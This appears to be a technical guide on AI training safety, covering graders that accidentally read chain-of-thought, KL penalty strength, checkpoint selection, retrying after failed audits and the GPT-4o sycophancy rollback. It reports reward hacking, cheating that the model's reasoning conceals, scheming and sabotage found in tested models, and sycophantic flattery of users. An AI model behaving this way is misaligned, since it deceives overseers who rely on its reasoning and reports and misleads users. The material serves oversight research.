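When Redwood criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect graders that read the chain of thought, and a scan of past training runs found some that had been used on recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of samples. Even informed outsiders evidently couldn't tell from the finished models whether graders had read the reasoning.

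Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) examines OpenAI's case that the damage was small. OpenAI compared scores from graders that saw the reasoning with scores from graders that didn't, and found no easily measurable difference. OpenAI's monitorability score also stayed fairly steady through the affected training. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) had introduced tests of this kind before the accident became known. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected.

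Redwood mostly agreed. The evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that it would otherwise have had about releasing these models. Its remaining doubt is about rare but important sentences. Imagine that a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected samples, and that the grader marks down only those. The proportion of all samples involved would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 15 in a million.

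Redwood's review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed concerning statements of this sort at perhaps 3 per cent.

The comparison of graders can't exclude such an effect because graders disagree slightly anyway. Redwood estimates that a 1 per cent disagreement caused by the reasoning could have gone unnoticed. If the whole training run contained ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, the equivalent of up to

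1% × 1.5% × 10¹³ = 1.5 billion tokens

could have come from samples in which the reasoning changed the score. This is a deliberately pessimistic upper bound, but it is large compared with most experiments on how quickly training makes reasoning unreadable.

OpenAI ran its own experiments on that question, and all but one exposed more samples to the pressure than the accident had. The properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood finds this persuasive for those properties but would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments and measure rare admissions of bad intentions, which the pressure may affect differently.

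Redwood's two reviews are compatible, although one is much harsher. The OpenAI review is mainly about whether a small exposure damaged particular models, and the Anthropic review is about whether a company can carry out its own training plan. Redwood makes the same demand of both companies on process. It expects these mistakes to become more likely as AI systems take over development, because current models mainly try to do well on whatever someone might check.

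### Pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly

Hiding the chain of thought from the grader protects the reasoning only partly, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, and a penalty on one can change the other. If a grader marks down answers that admit to a shortcut, training makes such admissions less likely in general, and the model may also stop making them in its reasoning. The OpenAI review calls this spillover and describes it as plausibly more harmful than the small accidental exposure.

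One of Redwood's researchers makes a similar guess about Anthropic's models, which he thinks reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He attributes this largely to training that in effect penalised the reasoning, though not mainly through the accidents. Claude models sometimes reason in the answer, which graders are meant to read, and don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answer. A developer who wants to limit spillover could therefore check whether the model keeps its reasoning out of the final answer.

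Penalties on length act on the reasoning directly, even when no grader reads a word of it. A developer may want shorter reasoning because it costs less to run, and can subtract a small amount, c, for each token:

reward = task score − c × number of tokens

Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that the tests check only one case, so it will hard-code the answer. It can get a high score without writing this, so the length penalty favours leaving it out. There is some experimental support for this concern. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) worked with a model whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression.

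Reducing c doesn't always weaken the pressure. If all eight answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only in length, and the formula for the advantage becomes

Aᵢ = −(length of answer i − average length) / standard deviation of length.

c has cancelled out. However small the penalty, the shortest answers in that group get a full-sized push, and this happens more often as the model improves and more groups are entirely correct. Versions of the method that don't divide by the standard deviation avoid the problem. An agent that lowers c tenfold to protect the reasoning may otherwise achieve much less than it expects.

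Some training data puts the same pressure on the reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. Anthropic filtered transcripts from earlier models, using filters that had access to the reasoning, then fine-tuned on what remained. If a filter discards suspicious reasoning, the next model learns to write reasoning that looks clean. Models trained on an earlier model's outputs may also inherit its omissions, so a fault in one run can persist in later models after it has been fixed in the original. The KL penalty can also act as a hidden reward on the reasoning, because it usually applies to the reasoning tokens too.

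These effects may add up. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what its reasoning says. Better base models can also do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI considers its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who test unreleased models for the UK's AI Security Institute, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

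Bakker and Anwar tried to reverse the damage with a further stage of training. It rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, using a quantity called mutual information:

average of log [p(output | question, reasoning) / p(output | question)]

The value is high when the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. It improved monitorability in all three of the tested models with degraded reasoning, one of which had previously been trained against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

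This reward still depends on the chain of thought, although it doesn't penalise particular admissions. A model could in principle score well by stating its final answer early and leaving out its reasons for choosing it. A team that adopts the method should measure whether the reasoning still reveals cheating, as well as whether it predicts the output.

### Testing what a grader reads

The simplest protection is to delete the chain of thought before passing a response to any grader. Someone then has to confirm that the deletion works in every environment. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of the exact text that reward functions receive. A sample of that size is much more likely to miss a failure that exposes the chain of thought in only a few episodes than one that exposes it in many.

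| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Chance that 1,000 samples miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 0.02% | Practically zero |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 22% | Practically zero |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 99% | 90% |

A random sample would almost certainly have caught Anthropic's larger fault but not its smaller one. These faults tend to occur in particular environments, so checking a few examples from each environment is more reliable than drawing the same number from the whole run. Reviewers should repeat the check whenever anyone adds an environment or edits a grader, and again near the end of training, when a small exposure may have more influence.

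Software can test many more cases by changing only the reasoning. It replaces the chain of thought in a finished transcript, keeps every action and the final answer the same, and scores both versions. If the reward changes, the grader is reading the reasoning. Grader models can score identical text slightly differently, so the test should also score some unchanged transcripts twice for comparison. The replacements should include explicit admissions of cheating, because a grader that ignores most reasoning may still react to those.

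This test can't detect spillover or the effect of a length penalty, because both can occur without the grader reading anything. To look for them, a team can give each checkpoint the same set of tasks with known loopholes and count how often the model cheats and how often it cheats without saying so. The team needs both counts because, as Google's run shows, mentions of cheating can fall while the model's solutions still cheat.

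## Setting the strength of the KL penalty

Raising beta, the strength of the KL penalty, can make the trained model safer or less safe, depending on which behaviors the reward reinforces and how well the reference model behaves.

### What the penalty measures

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the trained model gives an answer probability p and the reference model gives it p_ref, then

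KL = average of log [p(answer) / p_ref(answer)],

where the average runs over answers that the trained model writes. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, gives the usual way to estimate it: sample some answers, score every token under both models, and add up the differences in log-probability.

The KL penalty does much more to discourage new habits than to preserve occasional old ones, such as admitting doubt in one answer out of ten. If the trained model always does something that the reference model does 1 per cent of the time, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6. If it never does something that the reference model does 10 per cent of the time, the divergence is only log (1/0.9), or 0.11.

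The average also covers only the training prompts. In a run on mathematics problems, the penalty keeps the model's mathematical writing close to the reference model's, but refusals can weaken without raising the measured divergence.

### The best trade-off between reward and drift

With the penalty included, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL.

Dividing this by beta and rearranging gives a constant minus the KL divergence from one particular distribution. The best possible model is therefore that distribution:

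best p(answer) = p_ref(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model takes a shortcut 1 per cent of the time. The grader gives the shortcut a score of 1, while honest attempts all fail and score 0. At a beta of 0.2, the shortcut's weight is multiplied by exp(1/0.2), or 148, so it rises from 0.01 to 1.48. The weight of honest attempts stays at 0.99. The shortcut's share becomes 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or 60 per cent. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a shortcut a thousand times rarer.

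| Beta | exp(1/β) | Final share of a shortcut that starts at 1% | Final share of a shortcut that starts at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.007% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 18% |
| 0.04 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

The change is abrupt. At EasyDeL's default of 0.04, the model would already adopt either shortcut if training ran long enough.

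Only the ratio of reward to beta matters in this formula. If an agent doubles every reward, the effect is the same as halving beta, but a reviewer who checks only beta won't notice. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group of answers, so the table is only a rough guide for that method.

Real runs don't reach the optimum either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) compared three common training methods, including GRPO, with the highest reward possible for the same divergence, and all three fell well short. A run also stops after a limited number of steps, so a penalty too weak to change the eventual outcome may still slow the model enough that the run ends before reaching it.

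### Why developers add the penalty, and why many have dropped it

Developers add the penalty partly for stability, since a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model, according to Lambert. It also helps keep the model's text readable and limits how far the model can exploit a flawed reward.

Software was choosing beta in the first work that trained language models on human preferences. People set a target divergence, and a controller adjusted beta as the run went on:

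new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e),

where e is the relative gap between the measured divergence and the target, capped at 0.2 in either direction. Beta could therefore change by at most 2 per cent at a time. Runs with different seeds ended with about the same amount of drift, which made them easier to compare. This is a reasonable form of delegation, because the person decides how much drift to allow and the software finds the number that produces it. Hugging Face has since removed its version of the controller.

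Developers now tend to use a small fixed beta or none. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, all Chinese open-weight models, use no KL penalty. His own team tried a small penalty on TMax, an agent that works in a command-line terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set beta to zero. A search program that ranks runs by reward would probably make the same choice, even if it made the model less safe.

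The change came partly because checking programs are harder to exploit than learned reward models. It also came because long tasks with tools cause a different kind of instability, in which the copy of the model that writes the answers and the copy that the optimiser updates become increasingly different. Newer recipes skip tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two copies. That may keep training stable, but it doesn't keep the model close to an earlier version whose behaviour somebody has tested.

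### How well it protects against a flawed reward

In theory, a weaker penalty makes grading errors much more harmful. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that an error in an answer's reward multiplies that answer's weight in the optimal policy by exp(error / β). If a grader overrates a bad answer by 0.5, the multiplier is 2.7 at a β of 0.5 and 148 at a β of 0.1. The researchers conclude that the damage grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks. The damage has a limit, because a model can do no worse than give the worst answer every time, but the formula suggests why a modest cut in β might suddenly lead to widespread cheating.

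In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on programming problems. The grader ran a testing function that the model could define, so an empty definition earned full marks. Without a penalty, the model exploited this in about half of its answers, even when the prompt forbade it. An ordinary KL penalty with a beta of 0.05 cut the rate to zero, but it also seemed to remove most of the benefit of training. Accuracy rose from 38.0 per cent to 40.7 with the penalty, compared with 45.4 without it. The accuracy figure without the penalty has a spread of 6.3 points, so the lost accuracy is much less certain than the drop in cheating.

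Zhao and colleagues then kept the same beta but changed the prompt used for the penalty. The model still earned its rewards under a programmer's system prompt, but the penalty compared it with the original model on answers written without that prompt. The trained model cheated in at most 0.2 per cent of answers and reached 44.2 per cent accuracy. Their explanation is that a default character influences the model under every prompt, so keeping that character steady discourages cheating everywhere while leaving the model free to learn the task. The result comes from one small model and one loophole, but the change is easy to try.

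*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the KL penalty on models trained to score well with a small judge. A much larger model then graded the results. When the small judge gave scores without reasoning first, its scores kept rising while the larger model's fell. KL penalties with betas from 0.001 to 0.1 did not reduce this reward hacking.

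The difference may come from how unusual the exploit looks. Zhao and colleagues' model never defined a fake testing function before training, so the penalty may have kept it from discovering the exploit. But text that a weak judge scores highly can consist of ordinary phrases, which add little divergence.

No value of β can separate cheating from honest success if both earn the same reward. The factor exp(reward / β) is then the same for both, so the best model has the same ratio of cheating to honest success as the reference model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested the consequences on a tiny model with about 100,000 weights, which learned multiplication from a grader that accepted some wrong answers.

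When the grader accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training without a penalty reduced the share of rewarded answers that were wrong from about 13 per cent to 2.5 per cent. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so when the grader rejected a wrong answer on one problem, that answer became less likely on the others too. A beta of 0.3 cancelled this improvement and lowered accuracy from 98 per cent to 82 per cent. The penalty helps only if the reference model's behaviour is better than what training would produce without it.

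### Cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention

The penalty can also make the chain of thought less honest. The UK AI Security Institute found this in 2026 while using open models to repeat Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking and broader misalignment. It trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS on programming problems, with betas of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. The system prompt described three ways to fool the tests, such as ending the program early with a code that signals success, and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat at most of the beta values. They became misaligned on other evaluations less consistently than Anthropic's model.

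With the KL penalty's beta set to 0.02, the Olmo model with 32 billion weights tended to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt. Without the penalty, its reasoning was more likely to mention the cheating. In a follow-up in June, UK AISI repeated the comparison with three seeds, and the penalty made the reasoning less faithful each time. In a single pair of runs with a Qwen model of the same size, about 70 per cent of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty, compared with nearly all of it with the penalty.

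The KL term made up only 2 to 3 per cent of the loss. It could still have a large effect because a cheating attempt earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning mentions the plan. The penalty, however, charges every token

β × log (p / p_ref).

Suppose the trained model begins an admission of cheating with a word that it uses half the time at that point, but that the reference model would use 0.1 per cent of the time. The KL penalty on that word is 0.02 × log 500, or 0.12. Reasoning that looks like an ordinary attempt incurs almost no penalty. Since open and silent cheating earn equal rewards, this small difference is enough to make silent cheating more common.

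Two results support this explanation. The divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower in runs with unfaithful reasoning. When the researchers applied the penalty to the answer alone, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half. The remainder needs another explanation, possibly spillover from the penalty on the answer.

The mechanism also works only if the model can cheat without first working out how in writing. If it needs the written reasoning to find the exploit, the reward favours keeping that reasoning. UK AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on environments with known loopholes, and the models could almost always find the exploits without reasoning in text.

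Memorisation is another possible cause, because the same three tricks worked on every problem. The researchers think it unlikely, since Olmo learned the same tricks without the penalty and still described them. But memorisation and the penalty may work together. Once a model has memorised a trick, it no longer needs to reason about it, so the penalty can remove the reasoning without lowering the reward.

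The researchers could restore faithful reasoning by subtracting 0.5 points from the reward when a judge found a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. Passing the tests earned 4 points. However, this makes a monitor's verdict part of the reward, and the researchers are unsure about the side effects.

Models that cheated openly were about three times as misaligned on other tests as models that cheated silently, whether the open cheaters were trained without the penalty or with both the penalty and the reward for faithful reasoning. The misalignment therefore seems to be linked more to the open reasoning than to the missing penalty. Perhaps a model that reasons about cheating learns a more general lesson from it than one that has memorised a trick. This result is a better reason to remove the loophole than to prefer silent cheating, which a monitor that reads the reasoning is likely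 to miss.

UK AISI doesn't know how often this happens in commercial training. Leading American developers don't publish whether they use a KL penalty. Accounts conflict even for open models. The institute lists Kimi among those that use such a penalty or an equivalent, while Lambert specifically excludes K2 to K3. The three loopholes were also very simple, and developers may filter out loopholes like these. Still, the institute argues that a company claiming not to train on the chain of thought should disclose any indirect pressure on it, including a KL penalty.

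### When the reward teaches safety

A strong penalty can also hold back safety training. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for confident answers, measuring confidence by how concentrated the token probabilities were. Models with some safety training tend to be more confident when they refuse harmful requests than when they comply, so this reward mostly strengthens refusals. It needs no labels or separate judge.

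They tested a Llama model with 8 billion weights against 20 kinds of jailbreak. Before this training, it resisted 84.3 per cent of attacks.

| Beta | Attacks resisted | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | Reasoning score fell by 5.6 points and programming by 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | Little change |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | Best scores in the sweep |
| 0.01 | 93.6% | Not stated |

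At a beta of 0.01, 6.4 per cent of attacks on the model succeeded, nearly four times as many as at 0.005. The penalty was pulling the model towards a reference model that was easier to jailbreak. A larger beta is therefore not always safer, since the largest of the four values tested gave the worst resistance to attacks.

The smallest beta isn't clearly the best choice either, even apart from the lost ability. Shen and colleagues report that models trained this way sometimes begin to refuse harmless questions, but they didn't test for over-refusal in their beta sweep. Some of the gain from 98.3 to 99.7 per cent could come from over-refusal.

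### What to ask about a proposed penalty

A reviewer should ask for beta together with the size of the rewards and the divergence that the run produced. If the proposal lowers beta, the reviewer needs to see how often the model cheats, at both the old and new values, on tasks with known loopholes. A higher task score doesn't justify the change on its own, because the score may have risen through the exploits that the penalty was discouraging.

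Teams should measure drift even when beta is zero. Lambert shows a run with no penalty that still logged its divergence from the starting model, and he cites research in which the loss of earlier abilities closely tracked this divergence. If the trainer doesn't record it, a team can estimate it by sampling answers from each checkpoint and comparing the probabilities that the checkpoint and the starting model assign to them. The prompts should include harmful requests and ordinary conversations without a system prompt, since divergence on the training problems may not reflect changes elsewhere.

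The reviewer also needs to know which tokens the penalty covers. If it covers the reasoning, and people rely on that reasoning to catch cheating, the team should run a second version with the penalty on the answer alone. In both versions, they should count the cases where the model cheats and its reasoning doesn't mention it. Someone should also read the reasoning from the second version, because the penalty no longer helps keep it legible.

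The proposal should name the exact checkpoint used as the reference model and give its safety results. When the reward teaches programming or mathematics, the reference should be a version that has passed the safety tests. When the reward is meant to correct a safety problem, the reference model has that problem too, and the penalty pulls the trained model back toward it. The team should therefore try several smaller betas and check each resulting model for over-refusal and lost ability. If the software replaces the reference with a newer copy during the run, the penalty limits only the drift since the last replacement, so the team should also measure total drift from the original.

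## Choosing which checkpoint to keep

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, and someone has to decide when to stop, which checkpoint to release and whether to merge several into one. In the four agent systems compared earlier, either the agent decided or a rule kept the checkpoint with the highest validation score. This setting takes the least work to change because the other checkpoints already exist, but a team that relies on one noisy score can easily choose badly.

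### Skill and safety peak at different times

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on insecure code for roughly 40 steps and saved a checkpoint about every five. At each checkpoint, they measured how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned. They also had it complete 240 neutral sentences, three times each, and compared its alignment score (out of 10) with the score of a copy trained on secure code. The table covers the seven runs that ended misaligned.

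| Model | Seed | Last step without significant misalignment | Skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base | 200 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B base | 200 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 200 | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the skill by then, so stopping early would have sacrificed little of it. But the right step to stop at was 24 for one Qwen3-235B run and 12 for the other, so a team can't just copy a stopping point from an earlier run.

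"Without significant misalignment" is also a weak standard. One run of the DeepSeek base model scored 1.34 points below its secure-code copy but still counted as aligned because the scores were noisy, while a Qwen run with a gap of 1.00 counted as misaligned. A limit on the size of the gap would be safer. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

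Early stopping works only if the model learns the skill before the bad behaviour. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average when they had done only 39 per cent of their learning. No checkpoint had both 90 per cent of the skill and an acceptable alignment score.

Scores can also rise and fall irregularly during training. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), one agent's task score peaked at 50.0 per cent at step 600 and fell to 45.1 by the end. Choosing by loss on held-out data would have meant keeping step 600 for the other versions too, although two of them were still improving when training ended. *SafeBranch* (2026) reports that the safety of one simulated household-style agent dipped at step 70 before peaking at step 90. An earlier checkpoint is not always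 safer, either. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues saw harmful compliance rise early in some runs and then largely fall back.

Two checkpoints with the same safety score can respond differently to further training. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained base models on safe answers, then on unsafe ones, then on safe ones again. They started the third stage from a checkpoint whose safety rate had returned to within half a point of its original value. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the model became safe again. In one series, a first stage of 1,024 steps left the average log-probability per token in the old safe answers at −1.04, compared with −1.38 in the base model, which makes each token about 40 per cent more probable on average.

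Similarly, after training on good advice had repaired a misaligned model, a few steps of training on bad advice misaligned it again. If a repaired checkpoint and one that was never misaligned have equal scores, the second is the better choice for anyone who expects further fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues explain the speed of such reversals partly by a "rebound force". If p is the probability of an aligned answer, its simplest form is

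rebound = −p × C₁ + (1 − p) × C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ measure how concentrated the aligned and misaligned answers are. Each equals 1 if there is only one possible answer. A model that refuses everything with the same sentence has a high p and a C₁ near 1, so the rebound pushes strongly away from safety. In their experiments, models trained on one fixed refusal did lose safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when both started from the same safety rate.

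### Merging a checkpoint with the original model

A team can also blend checkpoints. The Olmo 3 developers averaged two fine-tuned versions, but if both versions have lost refusals, their average probably has too. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, instead averaged the fine-tuned model with the model it started from:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × original weights + λ × fine-tuned weights.

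Researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion weights on four harmless tasks, using three seeds for each. The original model gave harmful answers to 1.2 per cent of 330 harmful requests.

| Task | Harmful answers, fine-tuned → merged | Task score, fine-tuned → merged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 14.8% → 6.4% | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| Medical assistance | 38.9% → 4.1% | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Programming | 11.7% → 4.3% | 0.74 → 0.75 |
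| Using tools | 3.5% → 2.4% | 0.96 → 0.96 |

Because the researchers trained adapters, this kind of merging only requires multiplying the adapter's change by λ, with no further training. They chose λ by its task score on validation data, without looking at safety, so a lucky choice of λ can't explain the safety improvement. The best values were around 0.5 to 0.6, so about half of the change was apparently enough for the task. Two more elaborate merging methods left 23 and 24 per cent of answers harmful on the medical task.

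The evidence covers only harmless data and models with 2 or 8 billion weights. The main comparisons also leave out an earlier checkpoint from the same run, which might have done as well. A team can't infer a merged model's safety from the two models that went into it. With Llama 3.1, the merged model gave harmful answers 1.9 per cent of the time, less often than either the original (5.9 per cent) or the fine-tuned version (9.8 per cent). Another merge could be less safe than both, so every merged model needs its own safety test.

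### The best of many looks better than it is

Each extra checkpoint or value of λ is another candidate, and choosing the best one is a form of optimisation even though no weights change. This choice favours safer models, but also models that scored well by chance or happen to suit the test.

Suppose that 20 checkpoints are equally safe, and that a team measures each one's harmful-response rate with a standard error of 1.5 points, as in the earlier example with 400 requests. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The winner will therefore look

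1.87 × 1.5 = 2.8 points

better than it is.

| Equally safe checkpoints compared | How much better the winner looks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points |

Checkpoints from one run, tested on the same requests, share some of their luck, so the real bias is usually smaller. Selection is also worthwhile when the checkpoints really differ. If the true rates have standard deviation τ and the measurement error is σ, the real part of the winner's lead over the average is about

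τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When both are 1.5 points, half of the lead is real. The team was right to choose that checkpoint, but its winning score overstates its quality, so the team should not report that score.

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this bias on tests of skill. For each of 75 runs, they picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other half. Choosing with about 300 separate validation questions didn't clearly beat keeping the final checkpoint either, and choosing by validation loss was about 0.7 points worse.

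These runs were short and mostly on mathematics, and Chang, Zhang and Wu did not measure safety. But if searching for the most accurate checkpoint improves accuracy so little, a team can reasonably choose a safer one nearby.

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that choosing a reinforcement learning checkpoint by its training reward, which requires no extra evaluation, can select one that hacks the reward or has overfitted. It proposes averaging recent rewards on the hardest examples instead. That may help when the grader is sound. But if the model can fool the grader, cheating raises the reward most on the hardest examples, so the method could be even more likely to select a checkpoint that hacks the reward.

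### Selecting on one test and reporting another

As with a search over learning rates, the remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one test and report its score on another. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared six checkpoints on 150 development examples and fixed its choice before running the final test of 945. *SafeBranch* used only 32 tasks for both purposes, and a single task moved its safety score by about 3 points, so its winning scores are probably too high.

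A selection rule can also put safety first, so that extra skill can't make up for a failed safety limit. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes such a rule for robot models. A checkpoint qualifies if it succeeds at no more than 10 per cent of the tasks it should now stop doing and loses at most ten points on the rest. The researchers keep the most skilled qualifying checkpoint, or the earlier one in a tie, and look at the held-out results only after that.

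Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new requests of the same kind corrects for a lucky score, but not for a model that suits the test. If the judge counts refusal phrases, selection favours checkpoints that use those phrases, and the same judge will inflate their scores on new requests too. The second test should therefore use a different format and a different judge. In its August study of agents that repair alignment failures, Anthropic gave the agents three to five benchmarks to improve for each failure and held out others.

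### When a model fails and the team tries again

Developers often respond to a bad test result by discarding the model and training another. Let a be the share of attempts that produce an aligned model, and m the chance that a misaligned model passes. If aligned models always pass, the probability that a passing model is aligned is

a / (a + (1 − a) × m).

With a at 10 per cent and m at one ninth, this comes to 50 per cent. The number of discarded models doesn't appear in the formula, so retrying does no harm as long as the attempts are independent and the test doesn't influence them. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this argument with an example that also gives 50 per cent. Adding the test to the training objective raises m to 1 and lowers the figure to 10 per cent, because training then produces models that pass whether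 or not they are aligned.

Real retries fall between these two cases. An engineer who reads the failed answers and adds similar training examples may correct those answers without fixing what caused them, which raises m. Repeated failures are also evidence that a is lower than the team thought. If only 1 per cent of attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has an 8 per cent chance of being aligned, instead of 50 per cent.

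The tests may also be weaker than they seem. When Anthropic tried its pre-release audit on three sabotaging models, the automated auditor alone found only one, and a person reading suspicious transcripts caught the other two. Three models are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if m were two thirds, the 50 per cent would fall to 14 per cent.

*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, accepts these risks and proposes that the developer audit the model at several points in training. After a warning sign, the developer looks for the likely cause, rewinds training as far as necessary and tries again with a change that addresses the cause. The essay suggests that excellent versions of all the detection methods it lists might still work after thousands of such rounds, whereas two or three methods might fail after a handful. It also recommends adding new tests late in the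 process. The figure of thousands is a guess, and nobody should rely on it when an automated search can run the rounds overnight.

Retrying without investigating seems acceptable when the failure looks like ordinary variation between seeds, such as when the harmful-response rate is slightly over the limit, other seeds pass, and the team changes only the seed. The team should set the maximum number of attempts beforehand and leave one test unused until the end.

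The team should find the cause first if the failure recurs with a new seed, or if the model deceived its testers, sabotaged work or seemed to recognise the test. In those cases, the next model to pass may have the same tendency and hide it better. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* suggests that a model's ability to evade tests may grow during training, so early checkpoints are useful for this investigation.

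Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 was good in some respects and incomplete in others. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot in 2025 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version, even internally. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to the snapshot's willingness to obey harmful system prompts. While investigating, it found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing such prompts, according to a passage quoted in *notes on claude 4 system card*. Anthropic did not consider the omission the sole cause, and it made several changes to training.

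By looking for the cause, Anthropic found a mistake in the data that a simple retry would have repeated. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, so it inferred from similar scenarios in its own audit that the behaviour was now roughly in line with that of other released models. Those scenarios were reasonable evidence, but rerunning Apollo's tests would have been a better check.

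### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o that had done well on most of its tests, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch.

| Evidence | What it showed | What it missed |
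|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good results, including on behaviour | No release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model | The metrics didn't separate a helpful answer from a pleasing one |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Nobody named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style |

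OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

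The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also used such ratings to judge the user trial, so the trial partly measured what training had just optimised. A good trial result was therefore weak evidence that the model had improved, and the expert testers were a more independent check.

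OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only an impression and the user trial looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes run an opt-in trial first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests address this failure. Blocking a launch on a tester's impression could also catch problems that nobody has a test for yet, but OpenAI did not explain who would decide when an impression is strong enough.

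## Deciding which settings a person must approve

In 2024, scientists from several countries proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. It recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, even when agents do most of the work.

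An automated search can try hundreds of values, so a team has to work out which settings are safety-critical. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies keep a list of what AI systems may do with each level of human approval, including none. A team can make such a list for a training run by asking five questions.

### Five questions about each setting

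1. How large is its measured effect on alignment?
2. Would an automatic test catch a bad choice?
3. Can the team undo the choice before anyone uses the model?
4. Could the choice weaken the means of oversight itself?
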